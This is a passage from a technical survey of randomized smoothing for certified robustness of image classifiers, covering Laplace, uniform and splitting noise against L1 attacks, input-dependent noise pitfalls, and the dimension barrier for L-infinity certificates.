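*From Approximation to Emergence* reduces the Wulff result to choosing the shape with the least boundary growth, which is a fair summary for uniform noise. For densities in general, the theorem is narrower. It compares symmetric densities whose level sets have the same volumes and shows that, when the losing share is exactly one half, it grows most slowly under densities with Wulff-crystal level sets. The theorem therefore identifies the best noise for inputs that the smoothed classifier only just gets right.

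Far from one half, the tail of the noise starts to matter more than the shape. The closed formulas for L1 show where the ranking turns over. Here the noise has standard deviation 1 in every value:

| p_A | Uniform on a cube | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 1.14 |
| 0.99 | 1.70 | 2.33 | 2.77 |
| Bound from 100,000 unanimous votes | 1.73 | 3.81 | 6.28 |

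Uniform noise gives the largest radius up to a p_A of about 0.93, but its radius can never exceed 1.73. The cube has sides of length 3.46, so a shift of 1.73 along one axis moves half of the noisy copies outside the original cube. The worst-case base classifier returns another class on all of them, which ties the vote even if it returns A on every noisy copy of x. The radii for the other two noises grow without bound as p_A approaches 1.

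The size of the cube's advantage over the ball against L1 depends on how we match the two noises. At equal volume, the ball loses certified probability 1.65 times as fast as the cube. If we match the standard deviation per value instead, which is how experimenters usually compare noises, the factor is 1.38.

The theorem also does not determine which density is best among those that share the crystal shape, such as a uniform cube and an exponential with cubic level sets. A separate bound from Yang et al. implies that in high dimension nearly any profile works about equally well, as long as the noise concentrates near one level set. Gaussian noise in 3,072 dimensions is within 0.02% of the bound. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, other cubic densities matched uniform noise against L1, and other spherical densities matched the Gaussian against L2. Concentrating density at the origin,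 as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had proposed, reduced the radii.

The theorem doesn't cover how well a network learns under the noise, which turned out to matter a great deal. Yang and colleagues trained a fully connected network with Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise of equal standard deviation, and its clean accuracy was the same for all three. With convolutional networks, uniform noise gave much higher accuracy, but the advantage vanished when they rotated the noise by a fixed random-looking matrix before adding it. They concluded that uniform noise did better against L1 more because it made training easier than because it gave larger radii at a given p_A. Models did best on the noise they were trained with, so swapping noises after training didn't help.

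Finally, the theorem covers only additive noise. Hiding pixels, deleting words and rotating images are all outside it.

### Different noise for different pixels

So far every input value has received the same amount of noise. That seems wasteful for a photograph, where the corners usually matter less than the centre. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, give a rule, as part of a method called UCAN, that converts any certificate for equal noise into one for unequal noise. Suppose noise ε certifies every change with ‖δ‖ ≤ R(p_A) in some Lp norm. Replace it by Mε + μ, where M is an invertible matrix and μ a fixed offset. The new certificate covers every change with

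‖M⁻¹δ‖ ≤ R(p_A)

where p_A now comes from votes under the new noise. The proof is a change of coordinates. Treat the stretching as the first layer of the base classifier, apply the old theorem, which allows any base classifier, and translate the result back. The offset μ drops out for the same reason, and the new certificate is as tight as the old one.

In practice M is diagonal, with a scale σᵢ for each input value. The certified region is then a stretched ball, and the largest ordinary ball inside it has radius min(σᵢ) · R. Hong and Hong found this for the Gaussian case in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022). For example, with two input values, scales of 0.5 and 2, Gaussian noise and p_A = 0.9, the region is an ellipse that reaches 0.64 along the first axis and 2.56 along the second, so the L2 radius is 0.64.

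Researchers often report a second number, the geometric mean of the scales times R, which increases with the region's volume. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) chooses the noise for each input to maximize this number. In the example it is 1.28, the same as for equal noise with σ = 1. It isn't a radius, because a change of 1.0 to the first value lies outside the ellipse even though 1.0 is below 1.28. A reader who sees "certified accuracy" in a paper on unequal noise should check which of the two numbers the axis shows.

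Unequal noise is clearly right when the attacker can change some values more than others. If the limit on the attacker is a weighted L1 norm, the Wulff crystal is a box with its long sides along the values that the attacker can change most.

Varying the noise across the input also helps when a model makes many predictions from one input, such as a label for every pixel. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger et al., 2022) smooths each output with its own noise, weak on nearby parts of the image and strong on distant ones. The attacker must then split one budget among all the outputs. Suppose a model has one output for each half of an image, and each output is smoothed with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 on its own half and 2 on the other. If p_A = 0.9 for both, each output has an L2 radius of 0.64, so an attacker with a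 budget of 0.8 might flip either one. Flipping both takes at least 0.88, so at least one prediction is sure to survive. The paper computes the number of predictions guaranteed to survive with an integer program, or with a faster relaxation that is still sound. On segmentation and on labelling the nodes of a graph, the method gave better accuracy and stronger guarantees than earlier ones. The gain depends on each output relying mostly on its own neighbourhood.

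For ordinary classifiers the gains depend heavily on how the defender picks the scales. Hong and colleagues tried three ways:

- A fixed pattern, with less noise in the centre of the image, raised certified accuracy by radius only slightly and lowered it on CIFAR-10.
- A single noise map learned for the whole dataset gave a modest gain by radius and a large one by volume.
- A small network that produces a new map and offset for each image gave the headline results. On CIFAR-10 at L2 radius 2.25, certified accuracy was 65%, against 23% for the best earlier method. On ImageNet at radius 3.5 it was 38%, against 19%, although it trailed the best earlier method at radii up to 1.5.

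### When the noise may depend on the input

The third set of results has a serious problem. A certificate compares the votes at x and x + δ under the same noise distribution. Hong and colleagues compute the noise map from the clean image, and their proof keeps it fixed while the attacker changes the input. But a deployed classifier receives only x + δ, so it runs the noise network on that and gets a different map.

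In an extreme case, a noise network could predict the class of the image and return the offset that moves the image onto a stored picture of that class. All the noisy copies are then centered on the stored picture, p_A is close to 1, and the formula gives a huge radius. But an attacker only has to fool the noise network, which is an ordinary network with no guarantee.

Hong and colleagues defend the design by arguing that smoothing always certifies a particular clean input. The votes at that input do determine p_A, but the smoothed classifier must still be a single function of whatever input arrives, and theirs is not. The 65% and 38% are not certified accuracies against an attacker who alters the input until someone bounds how the map changes under attack.

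Such a bound is hard to get in high dimension. *SmoothMix* (2021) proves that if the noise scale differs between two inputs, however close together they are, the worst-case guarantee collapses as the dimension grows. This happens because noise vectors in high dimension almost all have nearly the same length. On ImageNet, with 150,528 values per image, Gaussian noise has a typical length of about 388σ, with a standard deviation of about 0.7σ. Raising σ by 1% increases the typical length by 3.9σ. A base classifier that returns A only when the noise length is below the midpoint of the two typical lengths would give A 99.7% of the vote at one scale and 0.3% at the other.

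Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, showed that several earlier input-dependent methods had no valid guarantee for this reason. A defender has three sound options:

- Fix the noise map before any input arrives. A pattern, a map learned from the training set, or a different map for each output all qualify.
- Let the scale change with the input, but so slowly that the certificate can absorb the change. Súkeník and colleagues worked out the theory. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports no notable gain in certified accuracy over fixed noise from their version.
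- Remember past inputs. Eiras and colleagues generalize a scheme that stores the noise used for each certified input, so that the same noise applies throughout its region. The classifier's answers can then depend on the order in which inputs arrive.

### Laplace or uniform noise against L1

Hong and colleagues conclude that Laplace noise does best against L1, whereas Yang and colleagues found uniform noise best, as the cube theorem would suggest. Their results conflict less than their conclusions. In Hong and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 table, uniform noise has the highest certified accuracy at L1 radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, with 84%, 82% and 76% against 75%, 70% and 66% for Laplace, but it drops to zero at 2.0. Gaussian noise leads from 2.0 to 3.0 and drops to zero at 4.0, and Laplace leads only from 3.5.

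Those drops occur at the radii given by the formulas. Hong and colleagues fixed the standard deviation at 1, and their noise network could only shrink it, so the ceilings on the certified radius are those in the last row of the L1 table above, which are 1.73 for uniform noise, 3.81 for Gaussian and 6.28 for Laplace. Yang and colleagues trained models at many noise levels, up to a standard deviation of 3.5 for uniform noise, and took the best model at each radius. That raises the ceiling for uniform noise to about 6.

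The per-image offsets probably bias the comparison further towards Laplace noise. They make the noisy images easy to classify, which pushes p_A towards 1, where Laplace noise has the largest radius at a given standard deviation. They may also remove the training advantage that uniform noise has with convolutional networks. All of these L1 figures come from the per-image noise maps, so they have the same flaw as the L2 figures. Yang and colleagues' comparison is the relevant one for a classifier with fixed noise and a free choice of scale, and it favours uniform noise.

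## Certifying against L1 changes with Laplace, uniform and splitting noise

On a CIFAR-10 image, an L1 radius just over 4 covers an attacker who changes four of the 3,072 values across their whole range, or 1,020 values by one brightness level out of 255. Laplace and uniform noise both give an L1 radius in closed form. Splitting noise, a later method, uses the same formula as uniform noise but makes the images easier to classify, and it needs no random sampling for ordinary image files.

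### The Laplace and uniform formulas

For Laplace noise, which has a density proportional to exp(−|t|/b) in each value, the log-concave theorem gives the L1 radius

r = −b · ln(2(1 − p_A))

For uniform noise between −λ and λ it gives

r = 2λ(p_A − 1/2)

The standard deviation is √2·b for Laplace noise and λ/√3 for uniform noise, so a standard deviation of 1 means b = 0.71 or λ = 1.73.

Certification follows the same procedure as with Gaussian noise, but the last step uses the new formula. If the network rescales its input, the defender adds the noise before the rescaling, because the radius is in the same units as the input to which the noise is added.

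Training the base classifier on images with the chosen noise greatly improves certified accuracy. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports that, on CIFAR-10 at L1 radius 0.5, uniform noise certifies 70% of the images with noise in training and 10% without it. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a classifier that gives every image the same label also scores 10% at any radius, and L1 results near or below that figure are not useful.

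### Why uniform noise beat Laplace noise

At equal standard deviation, uniform noise gives the largest certified radius when the vote is close, and Laplace noise does when it is lopsided. But when Yang and colleagues trained networks and measured certified accuracy, uniform noise did clearly better. On ImageNet at radius 1, it reached 49%, against 40% for Laplace noise with the radius that Teng and colleagues derived in 2019. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 43% and 16% at radius 2, and 18% and 3% at radius 4, where Laplace noise did worse than a constant classifier.

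The formulas can also be turned around to give the vote share that each noise needs for a given radius. What matters is the ratio of the radius to the standard deviation:

| Radius ÷ standard deviation | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 2.0 | impossible | 0.98 | 0.97 |

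Uniform noise needs the smallest vote share when the ratio is below about 1.5, and the best models fall in that range. In *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, Levine and Feizi (2021) retrained the uniform models at 15 noise levels and recorded which level did best at each radius. For models trained on noisy images without further regularization, the best noise level gave a ratio between 0.86 and 1.25 at every radius from 0.5 to 4, and these models needed vote shares of 0.75 to 0.86.

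Laplace noise could in principle certify the same radius as uniform noise with a smaller standard deviation, but it would need a larger majority of the votes. For a radius of 2, Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 0.72 requires 99% of the votes, while uniform noise with a standard deviation of 1.75 requires 83%. The uniform noise distorts the images much more, but the accuracies above suggest that networks reach the required majority far more often with it. Uniform noise also has the training advantage with convolutional networks that Yang and colleagues found.

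As a rule of thumb, their ratios suggest trying λ between about 1.4r and 2r for a target radius r. A λ below r cannot work, because the formula never gives a radius above λ. Laplace noise still makes sense when the noise must stay low and the model's votes are nearly unanimous, since it gives the largest radius of the three once p_A passes about 0.95.

Better training helped as much as better noise did. Stability training, which penalizes a network for giving different predictions on clean and noisy copies of an image, raised certified accuracy with uniform noise on ImageNet at radius 4 from 25% to 39%. On CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy from 18% to 28%, and adding extra training data or pre-training brought it to 31–33%. The radii were of the same order on both benchmarks, although an ImageNet image has 49 times as many values. Yang and colleagues point out that their theory predicts this, because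 a certificate that uses only the vote share cannot reach L1 radii that grow with the number of values.

### How splitting noise works

When λ is large, most noisy values under uniform noise carry no information about the original pixel. Suppose λ = 1.5, so that a random number between −1.5 and 1.5 is added to a pixel value between 0 and 1. Any noisy value between −0.5 and 1.5 is equally likely whatever the original value was, and two thirds of noisy values fall in this range. For any λ of at least 0.5, the uninformative range runs from 1 − λ to λ, and a noisy value falls into it with probability (2λ − 1)/(2λ). At a standard deviation of 3.5, the largest that Levine and Feizi tested, 92% of noisy values fall in this range, which runs from −5.1 to 6.1, and the network has to learn to treat them all as equivalent.

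Levine and Feizi's splitting noise puts one fixed number in their place. For λ of at least 0.5, it treats each input value as follows:

1. Draw a split point s uniformly between 0 and 2λ.
2. If s is 1 or more, output 0.5, whatever the input value is.
3. If s is below 1, it cuts the range from 0 to 1 in two. Output the midpoint of the piece that contains the input value, which is s/2 for a value up to s and (1 + s)/2 for a value above s.

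With λ = 1 and a pixel value of 0.3, a split point of 0.2 gives an output of 0.6, which is only possible if the pixel value is above 0.2. A split point of 0.7 gives 0.35, which is only possible if the pixel value is at most 0.7. A split point of 1.4 gives 0.5, which leaves the pixel value unknown.

When λ is below 0.5, one split point is not enough, so the method splits the range at s and every 2λ after that. It then replaces each value with the midpoint of its cell.

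The certificate has a short proof. Take a clean input x and an attacked input x + δ, and apply the same split points to both. The outputs for value number i differ only if the split point falls between the clean value and the attacked one. A split point that is uniform over a length of 2λ does this with probability |δᵢ|/(2λ). If the attacker moves the pixel from 0.3 to 0.45, for instance, and λ is 1, the output changes for 7.5% of the split points. The probability that any output at all differs is at most the sum of these probabilities over all values, which is

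‖δ‖₁ / (2λ)

In every other case the base classifier receives the same array for both inputs, so it returns the same class. The vote share of any class therefore changes by at most 1/(2λ) per unit of L1 change. This Lipschitz bound holds for any base classifier.

The radius follows in one step. An attack of L1 size r can take at most r/(2λ) from the share of class A and add at most as much to the share of the runner-up, p_B. So A stays ahead for every change with

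r < λ(p_A − p_B)

Setting p_B to 1 − p_A gives back the formula for uniform noise.

*Lipschitz Thinking*, a 2026 survey, describes Gaussian smoothing in similar terms and discusses it alongside networks whose architecture enforces a Lipschitz bound. The Gaussian bound applies to Φ⁻¹ of the vote share, which grows without limit as the share approaches 1, but the bound for splitting noise applies to the share itself, which is at most 1, so the certified radius cannot exceed λ.

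### One random number in place of thousands

The proof doesn't require the split points of different pixels to be independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, however the events are related. Each split point only has to be uniform between 0 and 2λ when considered alone. Levine and Feizi therefore generate all the split points from a single random number.

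The trick depends on the input having a limited number of levels. Pixel values in an image file are multiples of 1/255, from 0 to 1. Write q for the number of steps, 255 here. The method places the possible split points halfway between neighbouring levels, so that no pixel value ever lies exactly on one, and there are 2λq of them between 0 and 2λ. (The method rounds 2λ down to a multiple of 1/q first.) Moving a pixel by k levels crosses exactly k split points out of 2λq, which is the same probability as before. The procedure is:

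1. Before using the classifier, draw one offset for each input value at random and store the offsets for good. In practice it is enough to store the random seed with the model.
2. For each of the 2λq possible values of a base number, add the base number to every offset. Where the sum exceeds 2λ, subtract 2λ. The results are the split points for one copy of the image.
3. Run the base classifier on each of the 2λq copies and count the votes.

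This covers every random outcome, so the vote shares are exact. It takes 3,091 copies at a standard deviation of 3.5 and 441 at 0.5. If the split points were independent, the number of outcomes would be 2λq raised to the power of the number of input values.

The method fails without the offsets when λ is large. If all pixels shared one split point, then at a standard deviation of 3.5 about 92% of the copies would be uniformly grey images. The base classifier would give all of these the same label, which would then win every vote. With random offsets, each copy hides a different 92% of the values, which leaves about 250 informative values scattered over each copy of a CIFAR-10 image.

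A certificate from an exact vote holds with certainty, whereas a sampled certificate has a failure rate of 0.1% per input at the usual settings. The exact vote involves no secrets or randomness, so its certificate holds even if the attacker knows the offsets and the whole procedure. The defender also knows p_B exactly, and can therefore certify A with less than half of the votes. Suppose λ is 6.06, class A gets 45% of the votes and the runner-up gets 20%. Sampling gives no certificate, while the exact count gives a radius of 6.06 × 0.25 = 1.5.

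The guarantee covers only attacked inputs that lie on the grid of levels. Levine and Feizi consider this a mild restriction, because an attacker who has to save an image as a file ends up on the grid. A service that accepts floating-point arrays can round each array to the nearest levels, but rounding can double the size of a change, since a shift of just over half a level becomes a shift of a whole level. The certified radius for such a service is therefore half the stated one.

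### Why additive uniform noise needs independence

Levine and Feizi use an example with two input values to rule out generating ordinary uniform noise from one random number as well. In the example, λ = 0.5 and both values receive the same noise, ε₁ = ε₂, drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5. The base classifier returns class A if the first noisy value exceeds the second by more than 0.4.

Equal noise on both values leaves their difference unchanged. At x = (0.8, 0.2) the difference is always 0.6, so A gets every vote. At x′ = (0.6, 0.4), which is an L1 distance of 0.4 from x, the difference is always 0.2, so A gets none. The uniform formula, with p_A = 1, would give x a certified radius of 0.5, but an attacker can flip the prediction with an L1 change of 0.2, which shrinks the difference to 0.4.

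Splitting noise passes the same test. Suppose both values share one split point s between 0 and 1. The outputs for x and x′ differ only if s lies between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8, which has a total probability of 0.4. The base classifier receives identical inputs for the other 60% of split points, so no classifier's vote share can change by more than 0.4, the bound for an L1 distance of 0.4.

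With additive noise, every noisy copy moves when the input changes from x to x′, so the guarantee depends on how much the two sets of noisy copies overlap. Independent noise in every value spreads the copies over a square (or, with more values, a high-dimensional cube), and the squares for two nearby inputs overlap a lot. If all values share the same noise, the copies lie on a diagonal line, and the parallel lines through x and x′ never meet. Splitting noise leaves most copies unchanged when the input moves, so the overlap remains however the split points depend on each other.

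### What splitting noise gains in practice

Levine and Feizi repeated Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments and ran the one-number version of splitting noise under the same conditions. Their own figures for uniform noise were within 1.5 percentage points of the published ones. The table gives certified accuracy in percent:

| L1 radius | Uniform | Uniform, stability training | Splitting | Splitting, stability training |
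|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71 | 71 | 72 | 71 |
| 1.0 | 58 | 60 | 63 | 61 |
| 2.0 | 43 | 47 | 51 | 49 |
| 3.0 | 26 | 39 | 43 | 43 |
| 4.0 | 17 | 27 | 34 | 36 |

The best splitting result beats the best uniform result at every radius, by one point at 0.5 and by nine at 4.0. Stability training matters less for splitting noise and sometimes does harm, and Levine and Feizi do not explain why. On ImageNet they tested three noise levels, and splitting noise performed best in every setting, although stability training seemed to reduce its accuracy on clean images when the noise was strong.

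Each cell in the table is the best of 15 noise levels at that radius, so the results in a column come from more than one classifier. In the splitting column without stability training, however, a single classifier trained at a standard deviation of 3.5 gave the best results at radii 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0, with certified accuracies of 47%, 43%, 38% and 34%. It labelled 65% of clean images correctly, compared with 53% for the uniform-noise classifier trained at the same level.

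Splitting noise differs from uniform noise in two respects, the exact vote and the cleaner representation of hidden values. To separate them, Levine and Feizi also tested splitting noise with independent random split points and the usual sampling procedure:

- At the lowest noise level, a standard deviation of 0.15, all the methods did about equally well. Uniform noise was even slightly ahead with stability training.
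- At middle levels, independent splitting did no better than uniform noise, while the one-number version beat both. The gain there came from the exact vote.
- At high levels, the largest gap was between uniform noise and independent splitting. Here the gain came mostly from hiding values behind a single number.

A network could in principle learn to do the second job, because a simple function turns each uniform-noise value into a value with the same distribution as the splitting output. Levine and Feizi tried to get the benefit by putting a trained denoising network in front of the classifier, but the gap remained.

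The exact vote is also faster. At a standard deviation of 3.5 on CIFAR-10, it certified an image in 0.41 seconds on one graphics card, while uniform noise with 100,000 copies took 13.44 seconds. The ratio of these times, about 33, is almost exactly the ratio of the numbers of copies. The exact vote's running time grows in proportion to λ, so it is even faster with less noise.

These figures date from 2020 and 2021. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 accuracies of 84% at L1 radius 0.5 and 76% at 3.0, but it replaces vote counting with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network, so its numbers are not directly comparable to the earlier ones.

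### More radius from the same votes

Some later methods leave the noise and the classifier alone and improve only the certificate, for example by collecting more information about the base classifier. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) showed that the region certified from the vote shares alone can be arbitrarily small compared with the best possible one. Its method also uses how fast the vote share changes around x. If the share is high and nearly flat at x, the classifier in use cannot be the worst-case one, whose vote share falls steeply in the direction of the attack. Ruling out that worst case enlarges the certified region, and the paper reported higher certified accuracy against L1 attacks.

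A second way is to shrink the set of attacks. The radii so far cover attacks that move one pixel value by 4, but an image with a pixel value of 4 is invalid, and the system can reject it. *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* (Voracek and Hein, 2023) derived certificates that cover only attacked images whose values lie between 0 and 1. This significantly improved certified L1 robustness with the same classifiers and noise.

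The overlap argument explains the gain for uniform noise. The noisy copies of an input fill a cube with sides of length 2λ. When the attacker changes value i by δᵢ, the attacked cube overlaps the clean one over a fraction 1 − |δᵢ|/(2λ) of its width in that direction, and the total overlap is the product of these fractions. With λ = 6.06, changing one value by 3 leaves an overlap of 0.753. If no value can change by more than 1, the attacker has to spread the same budget over at least three values, which leaves an overlap of at least (1 − 1/12.12)³ ≈ 0.772.

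Spreading the change further only increases the overlap, so the worst attack moves as few values as possible by their full range. A has to keep its majority even if it loses every vote outside the overlap. For a whole number r, the certificate therefore covers every valid change of L1 size r if

(1 − 1/(2λ))ʳ > 3/2 − p_A

For sizes in between, the last value moves only part of the way and contributes the factor 1 − t/(2λ), where t is the fractional part of r. At a standard deviation of 3.5 the radii are:

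| p_A | Any change allowed | Values stay between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| 0.8 | 3.64 | 4.15 |
| 0.9 | 4.85 | 5.94 |
| 0.99 | 5.94 | 7.83 |

There is no gain below a radius of 1, where the attacker can still use the whole budget on one value. The gain approaches 39% for very large λ and a unanimous vote. Independent split points give the same overlap and so the same gain. The one-number version generally does not, because the base numbers that change one pixel may differ from those that change another. The sum in the proof can then be exact, and an attacker who knows the offsets can choose pixels that make it exact.

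The limited range helps Gaussian noise much more. If no value changes by more than 1, each squared change is at most the size of the change itself, so the square of the L2 size is at most the L1 size. An L2 radius R above 1 therefore covers every valid change of L1 size below R², where the general conversion gives only R. On ImageNet, the 37% certified accuracy that Cohen and colleagues report at L2 radius 1 also holds at L1 radius 1, where uniform noise has 49%. Their 19% at L2 radius 2 becomes 19% at L1 radius 4, where uniform noise without stability training has 25% and Laplace noise 14%. Their 12% at L2 radius 3 becomes 12% at L1 radius 9, a radius that uniform noise with a standard deviation of 3.5 cannot certify for any image, even with the improved formula.

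Uniform noise has a firm advantage over Gaussian noise only for L1 radii of a few units. A defender who needs a larger L1 radius on images should check what an ordinary L2 certificate already provides before training anything new. If the defender relies on that certificate, the system must keep pixel values between 0 and 1, either by rejecting inputs outside that range or by clipping them. Clipping never moves an attacked image further from a valid clean one.

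### Attack sizes between L0 and L1

Some attackers are better described by a size that lies between the number of changed values and the sum of the changes. For a number p between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the vote share p_A), the fractional size of a change is

|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δ_d|ᵖ

At p = 1 this sum is the L1 size, and as p falls towards 0 it approaches the number of changed values. Changing one value from 0 to 1 has size 1 for every p. Moving every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 has size 24 at p = 1 but 272 at p = 1/2. For small changes spread over many values, a budget in this measure therefore allows the attacker much less total change. Papers may state the radius as the sum itself or as the sum raised to the power 1/p, which is larger for p < 1 whenever the sum exceeds 1. At p = 1/2, a sum of 2 gives a radius of 4.

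*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Threat Models* (2022) extends the Lipschitz argument for splitting noise to fractional Lp attacks. The L1 proof works because a value that moves by t crosses a split point with probability proportional to t. A fractional certificate needs a probability proportional to tᵖ, which random cell lengths achieve. If the method cuts the range into cells of length L, starting from a uniformly random position, a value that moves by t lands in a different cell with probability min(t/L, 1). Let L be 1 with probability p and U^(1/p) otherwise, where U is uniform between 0 and 1. The average probability of landing in a different cell is then exactly tᵖ for every t up to 1. With p = 1/2, for example, a value that moves by 0.01 lands in a different cell 10% of the time.

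The rest of the proof is the same. The probability that any output differs is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual values, so the vote share of a class changes by no more than the fractional size of the attack. To certify larger attacks, the method can replace each value with 0.5 with probability 1 − 1/α, which divides these probabilities by α. The certified radius, measured as fractional size, is then α(p_A − p_B)/2. As in the L1 case, dependence between the values does not affect the guarantee, and an input with a limited number of levels has a limited number of possible cuts, so the vote can be computed exactly. This takes more copies than in the L1 case because the cell length also varies.

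An L1 certificate of radius r also covers every valid attack whose fractional size is below r, because a change t of at most 1 is never larger than tᵖ. The special noise improves on this by including short cells, which give the network more precise pixel values for the same α. The cells get shorter as p decreases. In the limit p = 0 they shrink to points, and the network receives each value either exactly or not at all. The noise is then ablation, and the fractional size is the number of changed values.

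## Certifying against L-infinity changes and the limit set by dimension

An L-infinity attacker may change every input value, as long as no single value moves far. L1 certificates are of little use against such attacks. On CIFAR-10, an L1 radius of 6 guarantees robustness only to L-infinity changes of up to 0.5/255. The usual L-infinity certificate is the Gaussian L2 radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), divided by √d.

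### Working the conversion

A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 values, so √d is 55.4. Dividing an L2 radius of 0.5 by √d gives an L-infinity radius of 0.0090, or 2.3/255. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values and √d is 388, so an L2 radius of 1 gives 0.0026, or 0.66/255. If the attacker has to save the altered image in steps of 1/255, that radius covers no change, because the smallest possible change to a value is 1/255.

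A defender usually starts from a target L-infinity radius and needs to know which L2 radius to reach:

| L-infinity target | L2 radius needed on CIFAR-10 | L2 radius needed on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 1.52 |
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 3.04 |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 6.09 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.17 |

Certifying an L-infinity radius of 8/255 is demanding but possible on CIFAR-10, where the top class needs 96% of the votes at σ = 1. On ImageNet, 100,000 unanimous votes certify an L2 radius of at most 3.8σ, so 8/255 needs a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the difference between a black and a white pixel. Cohen and colleagues' 12% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 3.0 on ImageNet corresponds to 12% at an L-infinity radius of just under 2/255.

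The region that Gaussian noise certifies is exactly an L2 ball, so the largest L-infinity radius it can certify is the L2 radius divided by √d. Zhang and colleagues proved that the same holds for a family of related densities with spherical level sets.

If the noise has a different standard deviation σᵢ for each value, fixed before any input arrives, the certified region is the stretched ball that Hong and colleagues derived. The largest cube inside it has half-width

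r = Φ⁻¹(p_A) / √(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_d²)

If σ is 0.25 for half of the values and 1 for the other half, this radius is 37% larger than the one a defender would get by dividing the smallest σ by √d.

### The dimension barrier

Yang and colleagues proved that no choice of noise can remove the factor √d, provided that the smoothing meets two conditions:

- Robustness: if a base classifier gives a class at least 1/2 + s of the votes at x, the class keeps at least half of them at every input within distance ε of x.
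- Accuracy: for any two inputs at distance 1 or more, there is some base classifier whose vote shares at the two inputs differ by at least ℓ.

If s is small enough compared with ℓ, then for any Lp norm with p above 2 the radius ε is at most a constant times d^(1/p − 1/2). For L-infinity, this limit is proportional to 1/√d. An ImageNet image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the limit is 7 times lower for L-infinity and 2.6 times lower for L4. The limit holds even if the noise distribution varies arbitrarily with the input. Gaussian noise reaches it up to a constant factor, so another distribution can improve only the constant, not the dependence on d.

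The proof treats smoothing as a map from each input to the probability distribution of its noisy copies. The distance between two such distributions is the share of one that does not overlap the other, which is also the largest possible difference between a base classifier's vote shares on the two inputs. Robustness requires nearby inputs to have nearly the same distribution, and accuracy requires distant inputs to have clearly different ones, so the map must roughly preserve distances.

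Such a map cannot exist in high dimension because distances add up differently in the two spaces. If we add d steps of equal length, one per input value, with random signs, the sum in Euclidean space is √d times as long as one step, because the steps are perpendicular. Distances between distributions grow at least this fast, up to a constant, a property called cotype 2. In the L-infinity norm, the sum is only as long as one step, because changing every value by t has the same size as changing one value by t. A map from one space to the other must therefore distort some distances by a factor of about √d. If a change of 1 to a single value stays visible after smoothing, a change to all values at once can be safe only up to a size of order 1/√d.

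The requirement that s be small excludes schemes that ignore the input. Suppose a scheme hides the whole input from the base classifier 60% of the time and shows it intact otherwise. Any class with 90% of the votes must be the class that the base classifier returns when the input is hidden. That class gets at least 60% of the votes on every input, so the scheme certifies an unlimited radius for a constant prediction.

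For L-infinity, the accuracy condition is stronger than Yang and colleagues' description of it as very mild suggests. Two images that differ in one colour value, 0 in one and 1 in the other, are at L-infinity distance 1, so the condition requires some classifier to tell them apart after smoothing. An image classifier rarely needs to do that. Gaussian noise with σ = 3.5 on ImageNet gives the same L-infinity radius, at the same p_A, as σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet noise hides any single value almost completely, but two images that differ by a similar amount in most of their values are as far apart, relative to the noise, as they would be on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5.

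A defender can make the same trade-off without the strong noise by averaging each block of 7 by 7 pixels, which turns an ImageNet image into one of 32 by 32 but removes fine detail. Averaging never increases the L-infinity size of a change, so an L2 radius of 0.5 on the small image certifies an L-infinity radius of 2.3/255 on the original. The barrier is strict only for tasks that depend on single values.

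Yang and colleagues describe two other papers from 2020 with related results. Blum, Dick and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, any noise that certifies an Lp norm with p above 2 must have large individual values. Kumar and colleagues showed that certain classes of distributions lose a factor that grows with dimension. The theorem of Yang and colleagues is more general because it doesn't restrict the class of distributions or how they vary with the input.

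### Noise families proposed for L-infinity

Cubic noise works poorly against L-infinity changes. Zheng and colleagues tested noise with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖∞/λ), which they call the exponential mechanism. An L-infinity shift of size r changes this density by a factor of at most e^(r/λ), which gives a certified radius of λ·ln(1/(2(1 − p_A))), the same formula as for Laplace noise against L1 changes. But λ must shrink in proportion to 1/d to keep the noise in each value at a fixed strength. With a standard deviation of 0.5 per value on CIFAR-10 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.12/255, compared with 2.9/255 for Gaussian noise.

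In their experiments on CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise still certified 40 to 60% of the test images at a radius of 0.006, while the exponential mechanism did so at 0.00015, a radius 40 times smaller. On ImageNet the radii were 0.0011 and 0.000007, which differ by a factor of about 160. These radii come from a Rényi divergence bound, and the exact Gaussian formula would give larger ones.

Zhang and colleagues had more success with a density that mixes two norms, proportional to

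‖z‖∞^(−k) · exp(−‖z‖₂² / (2σ²))

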